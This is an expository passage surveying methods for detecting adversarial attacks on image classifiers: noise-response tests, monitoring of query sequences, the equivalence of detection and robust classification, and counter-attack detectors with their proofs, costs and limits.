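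The exponential decline applies only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as n grows. If the noise has a fixed size per dimension, its length grows in proportion to √n, which cancels the decline. For example, if each dimension receives independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the movement towards a flat boundary also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability of crossing a boundary 0.3 away is then 0.13%, whatever n is.

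Sutton and colleagues also describe an exception at fixed length. If the distance from typical images to the boundary shrinks towards zero as n grows, random noise can still change the class with constant probability. But that classifier would make mistakes under ordinary noise, so few people would want to use it.

### Measuring how the scores respond to noise

Noise can still be useful if the defender looks at small changes in the network's scores instead of waiting for a new answer. Roth and colleagues based a detector on this idea. For an image that the network assigns to class y, the defender adds random noise η and computes

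[f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

for every other class z, where f_z and f_y are the logits of the two classes. A positive value means that the noise moved the image towards z. The defender averages this over many noise patterns and compares the result with what is normal for clean images and that pair of classes. If the shift towards any class is unusually large, the detector flags the image.

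The test relies on adversarial perturbations being finely tuned to an image. Adding noise disturbs this tuning, so the score of the original class tends to recover. In clean images, noise doesn't tend to shift the scores toward any particular class. The recovery in adversarial images is usually too small to restore the correct classification, so adding noise alone is not an effective defence.

A linear classifier would show no effect, because the changes caused by random noise would average to zero. The response must therefore come from the curvature of the scores. For a smooth network and weak noise with standard deviation σ, the average change is about σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives with respect to all n inputs. Slight curvature in many directions can add up to a measurable shift, so extra inputs may help this test, although Roth and colleagues did not isolate the effect of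 n.

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD attacks on a large residual network, with false alarms on 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6%, with false alarms on 0.3% to 1.9% of clean images. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 2/255 on ImageNet, compared with 8/255 on CIFAR-10. But an ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the total change could have a Euclidean length of up to 3.0, compared with 1.7 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet attacks therefore made smaller changes per pixel but were possibly longer overall, and the networks also differed, so the higher detection rate can't be attributed to dimension.

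The pattern of shifts often shows which class the image came from. A second classifier trained on these shifts restored accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to 92.7%, compared with 96.0% on clean ones.

A difference in boundary distance does not explain these results. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images were slightly further from the nearest boundary than the clean images, at an average of 0.37 compared with 0.27. The detector did worse against other attacks. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it caught 91.6% of CW attacks, with false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. When the PGD attacker took the detector into account, the detection rate for the large residual network fell to 71.4%, with false alarms on 4.5% of clean images.

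### Watching a sequence of queries

Some attackers can't see inside the network and can only submit images and observe the answers. Such a black-box attack can take thousands of queries, so the defender can compare queries instead of judging a single image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for queries that are unusually close together. An attack produces these because the attacker changes the image in small steps and, at each step, submits many random variations to estimate the best direction. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a faster version that reduces each query to a short fingerprint and looks for matching fingerprints from earlier queries.

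*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) compares the changes between queries instead of the queries themselves. For three successive queries, it computes the cosine of the angle between the change from the first to the second and the change from the second to the third. This measure directly uses high dimensionality.

Two independent random noise patterns are almost perpendicular when n is large. The angle between them has a mean of 90 degrees and a standard deviation of about 1 degree for n = 3,072 and 0.15 degrees for n = 150,528. The patterns also have nearly the same length. If an attacker adds three such patterns separately to the same image, the resulting queries form an almost perfect equilateral triangle. The direction from one query to the next then turns by about 120 degrees, which has a cosine very close to −0.5. Some attacks instead add and then subtract each pattern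 before trying the next, which produces turns of about 135 degrees, with a cosine of −0.71.

Unrelated photographs also give a cosine of about −0.5 on average, because each change again shares an image with the next, but their cosines vary much more than those of the attacker's noise. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* reports a mean of −0.494 and a variance of 0.148 for clean CIFAR-10 images. One standard deviation either side of the mean covers angles from 96 to 152 degrees, while the angles for the attacker's noise stay within about a degree of 120. Photographs differ mainly in a few broad features such as brightness, so their differences behave like vectors in a space of only a few dimensions. The attacker's noise uses all n dimensions, which keeps its angles close enough to 120 degrees to stand out.

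Park and colleagues collected the last 256 cosines in a histogram and trained a small neural network to recognise the patterns of six attacks. The network detected at least 99.4% of attack sequences on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Increasing n further would probably improve detection little, because the histogram's bars are 0.01 wide and the peak at n = 3,072 is already nearly that narrow.

The false alarm rate depended on how similar the legitimate queries were to each other. It was zero for shuffled CIFAR-10 images and for street scenes filmed from a moving car, 0.03% for ImageNet, and 18.0% for nearly identical film frames, compared with 25.5% for *Blacklight*'s method. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes this conflict between catching attacks and tolerating similar queries as fundamental to defences that flag queries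 that are too close together.

This approach also does nothing against an attacker who has a copy of the network, because they can prepare the adversarial image privately and submit it once, leaving no sequence of queries to examine.

### Detection and robust classification

These detectors all scored well against particular attacks. A much stronger requirement is that a detector handle every perturbation up to a given length ε. It must accept each clean image and classify it correctly, and for every altered version within ε, it must either raise an alarm or still give the correct class. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with such a detector could also build a classifier that is correct for every perturbation up to ε/2.

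If the detector accepts an input, the classifier returns the detector's answer. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that point.

If an attacker moves a clean image by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because the clean image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any other point the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, and therefore within ε of the clean one. Within that distance, the detector either raises an alarm or gives the correct class, so any point it accepts must be classified correctly.

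Conversely, a defender with a classifier robust up to ε/2 can build a detector robust up to ε by rejecting any input that has a point within ε/2 that the classifier assigns to another class. If an attacker could move an image by ε and have the detector accept it as the wrong class, the classifier would have to assign the midpoint between the two images to both classes, which is impossible. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy may be lower.

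The factor of two applies for any number of inputs and any measure of distance, including Euclidean length and the maximum norm. Letting a classifier raise an alarm therefore only partly avoids the limits set by the inevitability theorems. For example, if two classes are each spread evenly over half of the unit cube, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues shows that any classifier has one class in which at least 98.6% of points are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. No detector can therefore protect more than 1.4% of that class against perturbations of length 2. Such classes are nothing like photographs, but the same reasoning applies to any theorem that covers all classifiers.

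The main limitation is that the search is impractical for neural networks. Trying only two values for each of 3,072 inputs would mean checking about 10⁹²⁵ combinations, so a good detector does not provide a usable robust classifier. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computing power, currently limits robust classifiers. Adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on their CIFAR-10 training images but remain much less accurate on new ones.

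Tramèr used the result to check the claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known in 2021. The MNIST results of Ma and colleagues, for example, implied at least 99% accuracy under perturbations of length 2.1, while the best available classifier reached 72%. The results of Roth and colleagues, one of the two exceptions, implied at least 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of 4/255 per pixel, and existing classifiers already reached 79%. Many detectors have since failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked.

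Methods with mathematical guarantees come close to the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255. The detector is efficient enough to use, which shows that the exhaustive search is not always necessary.

### Recent detectors

Researchers still use LID and the Mahalanobis detector as baselines. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average for its class, relative to their normal variation. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares a new detector with both, using features from a ResNet. The new detector matched or outperformed them in simpler settings, such as FGSM and iterated FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10.

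*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) trained several small networks to imitate the features of a pretrained ResNet-18 on clean images only, so the method needs no examples of attacks. The detection score is the difference between their features and the ResNet's, which tends to be larger for images unlike the training data. The method outperformed the other detectors, including LID and Mahalanobis, on two of four image datasets. On the other two, it did about as well as they did against large perturbations.

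Rojas also tested the detectors against attackers with full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. The new method remained robust on two of the four collections and failed on the other two. All the other detectors failed on all four.

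## Detecting an attack by attacking the input again

An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation stops as soon as the network's prediction changes. The altered image therefore lies just past the decision boundary, while most clean images lie further from it. A defender can test for this by running a second attack, or counter-attack, on every incoming image. If a very small perturbation changes the prediction, the defender flags the image.

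Suppose a photograph of a cat lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.3 from the region that the network classifies as "dog". The attacker moves it by 0.31, which puts it 0.01 past the boundary. The defender sees only the altered image and searches for the shortest perturbation that changes its classification from "dog" to anything else. A step back of just over 0.01 changes it to "cat". On the original photograph, the same search would have returned about 0.3. The defender needs only a threshold for the perturbation's length, not a model of the data manifold or examples of attacks.

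Random noise could also push such an image back across the boundary, but Sutton and colleagues found that it rarely does when the number of inputs, n, is large, even if the boundary is nearby. A counter-attack follows the gradient instead of relying on chance to find the right direction.

### From a second attack to a detector

Worzyk and Kramer (2018), in *Properties of adv−1*, were the first to attack adversarial images a second time. They used up to five attacks, including FGSM, CW and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then ran every attack again on the altered images and compared the Euclidean lengths of the perturbations. When the second attack was CW or FGSM, its average perturbation was usually shorter on altered images than on originals. The main exception was images altered by BIM.

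This result alone does not show that the method can detect individual attacks, because Worzyk and Kramer compared 99% confidence intervals for the average lengths. With 1,000 images in each group and normally distributed lengths, the intervals can be separate even when the AUROC is only about 55%.

When CW was both the first and the second attack, the network returned to the correct class for 99.6% of altered images on MNIST, 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on ImageNet. For images first altered by BIM, the rate averaged over the second attacks was only 15.5% on MNIST and less than 1% on the other two datasets. Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer (2020), in *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition*, later applied the idea to voice commands and identified altered recordings with 99.9% accuracy in some cases.

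*Detection by Attack* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar method called "undercover attack". The method first adds adversarial examples to the classifier's training data, then trains a small second network as the detector. The detector measures how much the second attack changes the classifier's output probabilities, rather than how far it moves the image. An earlier paper, *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2019), also uses the ease of attacking images as a defence. A gradient search quickly finds misclassified inputs near almost any natural image, and the paper's detector checks for signs that tampering has changed this.

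These studies were experimental. Rottmann and colleagues outlined a mathematical explanation in September 2020 and came across the work of Zhou and colleagues while finishing their paper. They worked out the proof in later versions, the last of which appeared in a journal in 2023. The proof covers the Euclidean CW attack on networks with ReLU units and shows that if the attack runs long enough, the images it produces are easy to detect.

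### Why the attack ends on the boundary

The CW attack minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty with weight A. The penalty is zero once another class scores at least as high as the original class.

On the original side of the boundary, the penalty pushes the image towards the boundary and the squared distance pulls it back, but the push is stronger if A is large enough. On the far side, the penalty is zero, so the squared distance pulls the image back towards the boundary. A successful attack therefore crosses back and forth in smaller and smaller steps and can settle only on the boundary.

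To turn this into a proof, Rottmann and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides and is linear within each. They also assume the following:

- The step sizes shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite.
- The penalty weight is large enough, and the attack keeps reaching the wrong class instead of getting stuck on the original side.
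- Where several linear regions meet, their gradients are independent of each other or span the whole space. This ensures that the possible resting points are isolated, so the attack can't drift among them for ever.
- The border between two linear regions does not run along the decision boundary.

The last two conditions are hard to check in a large network. Rottmann and colleagues argue that exceptions are unlikely because they would require gradient descent to produce exact coincidences in the weights.

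Detection depends only on where the altered image ends up, which need not be the nearest point on the boundary. An attack that takes an inefficient route can produce a perturbation twice as long as necessary, but the image will still lie next to the boundary.

### Why the counter-attack stays close

Let x\* be the boundary point that the first attack approaches, and suppose the attacker stops within a distance ε of it. The counter-attack starts from this final image and minimises the same kind of objective, this time to leave the wrong class. Rottmann and colleagues prove that the counter-attack never goes further than 3ε from x\*.

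The outer shell of this ball lies between 2ε and 3ε from x\*. From any point in the shell, the directions to the starting image and to x\* differ by at most 30 degrees, so the pull towards the starting image also brings the counter-attack closer to x\*. Reducing the penalty also moves it partly towards x\*, because the penalty is linear in each region, zero at x\* and positive at the current point. A small enough step from the shell therefore always reduces the distance to x\*. From within 2ε of x\*, a step shorter than ε can't cross the shell.

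This requires the whole ball of radius 3ε to lie inside the unit cube and within the linear regions that meet at x\*. The gradient of the penalty must not be zero in these regions. If g_min and g_max are the lengths of the smallest and largest gradients near the boundary, a penalty weight of 8ε/g_min is enough for the counter-attack. The step size must be below

1 / (16 · (1 + g_max/g_min)²),

which is 1/64 if all the gradients have the same length and about 1/1,900 if the largest is ten times the smallest. The counter-attack must also stop as soon as it crosses the boundary.

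The starting image is within ε of x\* and the end point is within 3ε of it, so the counter-attack's perturbation is at most 4ε. The proof allows ε to be up to twice the image's actual distance from x\*, so the perturbation is at most eight times that distance. This bound shrinks to zero as the first attack converges.

### Separation in the limit

If the distribution of clean images has a continuous density and the boundary has no volume, clean images have a positive boundary distance with probability 1. There is therefore a positive threshold such that only 0.1% of clean images lie closer to the boundary. If the attacker runs the first attack for long enough, nearly all the altered images will have counter-attack distances below this threshold, so the AUROC will approach at least 99.9%. The same argument works for any smaller positive share, so the AUROC tends to 100%.

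The limit holds for every fixed n, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The theorem also depends on the number of steps in the first attack, which the attacker chooses. A longer search slightly shortens the perturbation but makes the image easier to detect, so an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to stop early or continue past the boundary.

An image in an ordinary file can't get arbitrarily close to the boundary either, because each input has only 256 possible values. If the rounding errors are independent, they shift the image towards or away from the boundary by about 0.001, whatever n is. If an attacker stops closer than that, saving the image may undo the misclassification. But 0.001 is very small compared with a boundary distance of 0.3.

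### Where the input dimension enters the proof

The dimension n appears explicitly in the condition on the penalty weight A. At the boundary, the pull back to the original image is twice the distance moved, so A times the gradient length must be at least that large. For example, with a boundary distance of 0.3 and a gradient length of 2, A must be at least 0.3. If A were 0.2, the attack would stop after moving 0.2, still in the original class.

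Rottmann and colleagues replace the unknown distance with the largest one possible in the unit cube, its diagonal of √n. A sufficient weight is then

A = 2√n / g_min.

The factor 2√n is 2.8 for two input dimensions, 111 for 3,072 and 1,036 for 268,203. This growth comes from assuming the worst case, but if the attacker moves the image by only 0.3, a factor of 0.6 is enough at any n. In the image experiments, the attack searched for a suitable weight between 0 and 10¹⁰, a range that covers all these values unless the gradients are extremely small.

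The number of steps could also depend on n, though no formula in the proof shows this. The guarantee applies only once the ball around x\* contains only linear regions that meet at x\*. Networks for larger images usually have more units and may divide the space more finely, so the attack might have to finish closer to the boundary before the proof applied.

### Overshoot compared with the clean distance

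With a finite number of steps, detection depends on how far the altered image lies past the boundary (the overshoot) relative to how far clean images lie from it. If both distances halve, the ranking of the images and the AUROC stay the same. Replacing the Euclidean length with the MSE doesn't change the ranking either, as long as all the images have the same size. The threshold does change, so a defender can't reuse a Euclidean threshold from small images on larger ones without checking it.

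A simple model shows what happens if only one of the distances changes with n. Suppose clean images have a median boundary distance of 0.3 and altered images have a median counter-attack distance of 0.03. Suppose also that both distances are log-normally distributed, with about two thirds of the images within a factor of two of each median.

| Change as n grows | Clean median | Altered median | Ratio | AUROC |
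|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 99.0% |
| Both distances fall sevenfold | 0.043 | 0.0043 | 10 | 99.0% |
| Only the clean distance falls | 0.043 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 64% |
| Only the overshoot falls | 0.3 | 0.0043 | 70 | over 99.9% |

A more vulnerable network is therefore harder to defend with this method only if the boundary moves closer to clean images faster than the attacker's precision improves.

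The attacker's precision can depend on n. Adam, the optimiser in the standard CW software, adjusts the step separately for each of the n input values. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step that moved every value by 0.01 would have a Euclidean length of 0.55 for n = 3,072 and 5.2 for n = 268,203. The final overshoot may not grow at this rate, because the steps usually become much smaller near the boundary and the software keeps the shortest successful perturbation it has found. But an experimenter who used the same settings at every image size could mistake poorer convergence on large images for an effect of dimension on the detector.

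### A test with two inputs

Rottmann and colleagues first tested the theory on two moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, one per class. They trained a network with one hidden layer of eight units on 2,000 points, and it classified 300 new points with 93.3% accuracy. Because the network had only two inputs, they could map its linear regions and decision boundary on a fine grid and choose penalty weights and step sizes that satisfied the theorem's conditions.

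They ran the CW attack and then the counter-attack on half of the 300 test points, and only the counter-attack on the other half. As they lengthened the CW attack to 2,048 steps, the AUROC rose to 100%. The share of altered points that returned to their original class also approached 100%, as it must with two classes once the altered points are close enough to the boundary.

Every counter-attack ended within 3ε of the boundary point, even when the ball extended into other linear regions, so the condition on linear regions was not necessary in this small network. The first attack had not fully converged after 2,048 steps, so good detection did not require the limit in the theorem.

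The same kind of experiment on CIFAR-10 gave similar curves, although the researchers couldn't check the proof's assumptions there. After 1,024 steps of the first attack, the counter-attack returned all but five images to their original class. Three of those five stayed in the wrong class, and two moved to a different wrong class.

### From 3,072 inputs to 268,203

Rottmann and colleagues say in their introduction that they will study how detection depends on the problem's dimension, but neither the paper nor its journal version contains such a study. The journal version moves directly from the two-moons experiment to the experiments on photographs. None of their experiments varies n while keeping the task and the network design fixed, so the nearest substitute is to compare their results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

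In this comparison, both attacks ran for 1,000 steps. The CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers. The ImageNet network, Inception, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 inputs. The table gives the results when the first attack and the counter-attack minimised the same norm. The L0 norm is the number of pixels the attacker changes.

| Norm | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet | Returned to original class, CIFAR-10 | Returned to original class, ImageNet |
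|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 91.86% | 98.73% | 99.88% | 100% |
| Euclidean | 99.13% | 96.04% | 99.94% | 97.20% |
| Maximum | 96.29% | 95.61% | 99.5% | 97.6% |

With the Euclidean norm, the AUROC was 3.1 percentage points lower on ImageNet, where n is 87 times larger than on CIFAR-10. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because the standard error of the ImageNet figure is only about 0.6 points, even though Rottmann and colleagues used 500 clean and 500 attacked images there, compared with 5,000 of each on CIFAR-10. In the model with log-normal distances, the AUROCs correspond to a ratio between the clean and altered medians of about 10.5 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet. If the model is roughly right, the ratio fell by less than half.

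The change can't be attributed to n, because the networks and the images also differ. ImageNet has 1,000 classes while CIFAR-10 has 10, so more of ImageNet's clean photographs may be close to a class boundary. Some classes, such as similar breeds of dog, are hard to tell apart at any resolution. The attack may also have converged less well on the larger images after the same number of steps.

The other norms do not show a consistent effect of dimension either. The AUROC hardly changed for the maximum norm and rose by 6.9 points for L0. On CIFAR-10, the best L0 threshold flagged an image when changing five or fewer pixels was enough to alter the network's answer. Counts this small produce many ties between clean and attacked images, and larger images probably allow a finer distinction.

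The number of classes affects the return rate more directly. With two classes, an image that leaves the wrong class has to return to the right one, while with 1,000 it could enter a third class near the same boundary point. This can matter even on CIFAR-10, where only 73.32% of images returned to their original class after a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. The AUROC still rose slightly, from 99.1% to 99.4%, so a defender can detect an attack reliably without being able to tell what the image originally showed.

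The first attack and the counter-attack can use different norms. The AUROC ranged from 89.23% to 99.73% across all combinations of norms, so a defender who doesn't know which norm the attacker minimised can still detect most CW attacks. The two preprints differ on whether the rows of the results represent the first attack or the counter-attack.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

For the Euclidean attack on CIFAR-10, Rottmann and colleagues chose a threshold that detected 4,817 of 5,000 attacked images (96.3%) and wrongly flagged 208 of 5,000 clean ones (4.2%). In this test, where half of the images were attacked, 95.9% of the flagged images had been attacked.

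If an attacker altered one in every 1,000 inputs, a million inputs would include 1,000 attacks. The detector would catch about 963 of them and raise about 41,600 false alarms, so only about 2% of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%, and the paper doesn't report how many attacks the detector would still catch at that threshold.

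The text of both preprints gives smaller error counts for the same threshold, with 16 false alarms and 56 missed attacks. With these numbers, nearly a quarter of the alarms would be real. But the larger counts are safer to use because they agree with the detector's stated accuracy of 96.1%, while the smaller ones imply 99.3%. The journal version gives neither set.

Images that cause false alarms lie unusually close to the boundary, where the network's answer is fragile even without an attack. Flagging them could be useful if a person or a slower, more reliable model can check them. A system that rejected every flagged image would turn away about 1 in 24 legitimate users.

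### The cost of a second attack

An ordinary classification needs one forward pass through the network. A counter-attack with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 forward and backward passes, and the search for a good penalty weight repeats the procedure several times. The attacker does this much computation only for the images they alter, while the defender does it for every input. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the defender runs 1,000 counter-attacks for each attack. Each pass also takes more computation on larger images.

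Rottmann and colleagues used fewer images in their experiments on ImageNet, and in those with the maximum norm on CIFAR-10, because the attack took so long.

A simpler second attack may be enough. Worzyk and Kramer used FGSM, gradually increasing the perturbation size until the network's classification changed. On CIFAR-10, this was the only second attack whose average perturbations were clearly shorter on altered images than on unaltered ones for all five first attacks. On MNIST, it returned an average of 72.4% of images to the correct class across all the first attacks, more than any other second attack.

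### Attacks that continue past the boundary

The CW attack is easy to detect this way because it minimises the distance from the original image. PGD and BIM can keep increasing the network's error after the predicted class has changed, which moves the image deeper into the wrong class. The counter-attack then needs a larger perturbation, as it would for a clean image, so the two are harder to tell apart. The low return rates for BIM fit this explanation.

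An attacker can also adjust the CW attack's confidence setting, which makes the wrong class's logit exceed the others by a chosen margin. Rottmann and colleagues set it to zero, in line with their theory, and left other values to future work. They say they do not claim that the counter-attack is impossible to bypass.

In the model with log-normal distances, bypassing the test would take only a small additional perturbation. A threshold that flags 4.2% of clean images lies at a distance of about 0.09. If the boundary is flat, an attacker who would otherwise move a typical image by 0.3 can move it by 0.39 and pass the test. For 3,072 inputs, the typical change per input rises from 1.4 to 1.8 steps on the 0–255 scale, so the perturbation is probably still invisible. Its length increases by the same percentage at every n if the threshold and the boundary distance change in proportion.

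A defender can make evasion harder by combining the counter-attack with a detector for larger perturbations. An input pushed further past the boundary is harder to detect by counter-attack, but it also lies further from the data manifold, where the second detector works best. *Attack as Defense* (2021) describes a related method, tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that scores an input by how easy it is to attack. It combines this score with a detector for large distortions and with adversarial training, which moves the boundary further from clean images, allowing a higher threshold. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of attacks designed to evade the defence fell from 72% to 0%, though a new attack could do better than those tested.

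### What an exact counter-attack guarantees

If the counter-attack always finds the nearest point of another class, the defence is guaranteed to work against every attack up to a chosen size. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) analyses a system that rejects any input whose distance to the decision boundary is at most ε. An attacker who moves an image by no more than ε can't get a wrong answer accepted, because the original image belongs to another class and lies within ε of the altered one, so the exact search finds it or something closer. The theorem as printed refers to attacks of length "greater than or equal to" ε, but the proof covers those of length up to ε.

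Tramèr's argument for building a detector from a robust classifier also applies here. If an image's boundary distance is D and the detection threshold is ε, the attacker has to move the image by at least D + ε to get a wrong answer accepted. With a D of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.09, the minimum is 0.39, the same distance the attacker needed in the example with a flat boundary. The defence therefore adds the threshold to the distance an attacker must cover, and the defender can't raise the threshold without rejecting more clean images.

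The number of inputs, n, affects this guarantee when the defender and the attacker use different norms. A Euclidean check with radius ε protects against maximum-norm changes only up to ε/√n. If ε is 0.5, this limit is 0.009 per input for 3,072 inputs, or 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. For 268,203 inputs, it is a quarter of a step.

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, so no known exact search is fast in every case. But an attacker who wants to fool the system with a perturbation longer than ε faces a problem that complexity theorists believe is harder still. The attacker must find a misclassified input with no differently classified input within ε, and checking even one candidate requires solving the defender's problem. When a defence instead makes the network robust during training, the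 attacker has the easier problem.

These statements concern the worst case, so they do not show that typical networks are hard to fool. Marro and Lombardi expect the system to be easy to fool when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

They also measured how much accuracy a defender loses by using ordinary attacks instead of an exact search. For about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they took the shortest perturbation, in the maximum norm, that any of six attacks or random noise found. They compared its length with the exact distance computed by a mathematical solver. Across nine networks for each dataset, the ordinary attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The error was predictable, so a defender could correct for most of it. A faster version of the attacks, which ran in about eight hours on a desktop computer, was almost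 as accurate.

The exact solver made larger tests impractical. The experiment took about 45,000 processor-core hours, even though the largest network had only about 80,000 parameters. The CIFAR-10 networks were at most 56% accurate on clean images. Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out the 12% to 16% of cases in which the solver did not find the exact answer. The small errors are encouraging for counter-attacks on small networks, but they may not stay small for a network like Inception, with millions of parameters and 268,203 inputs.
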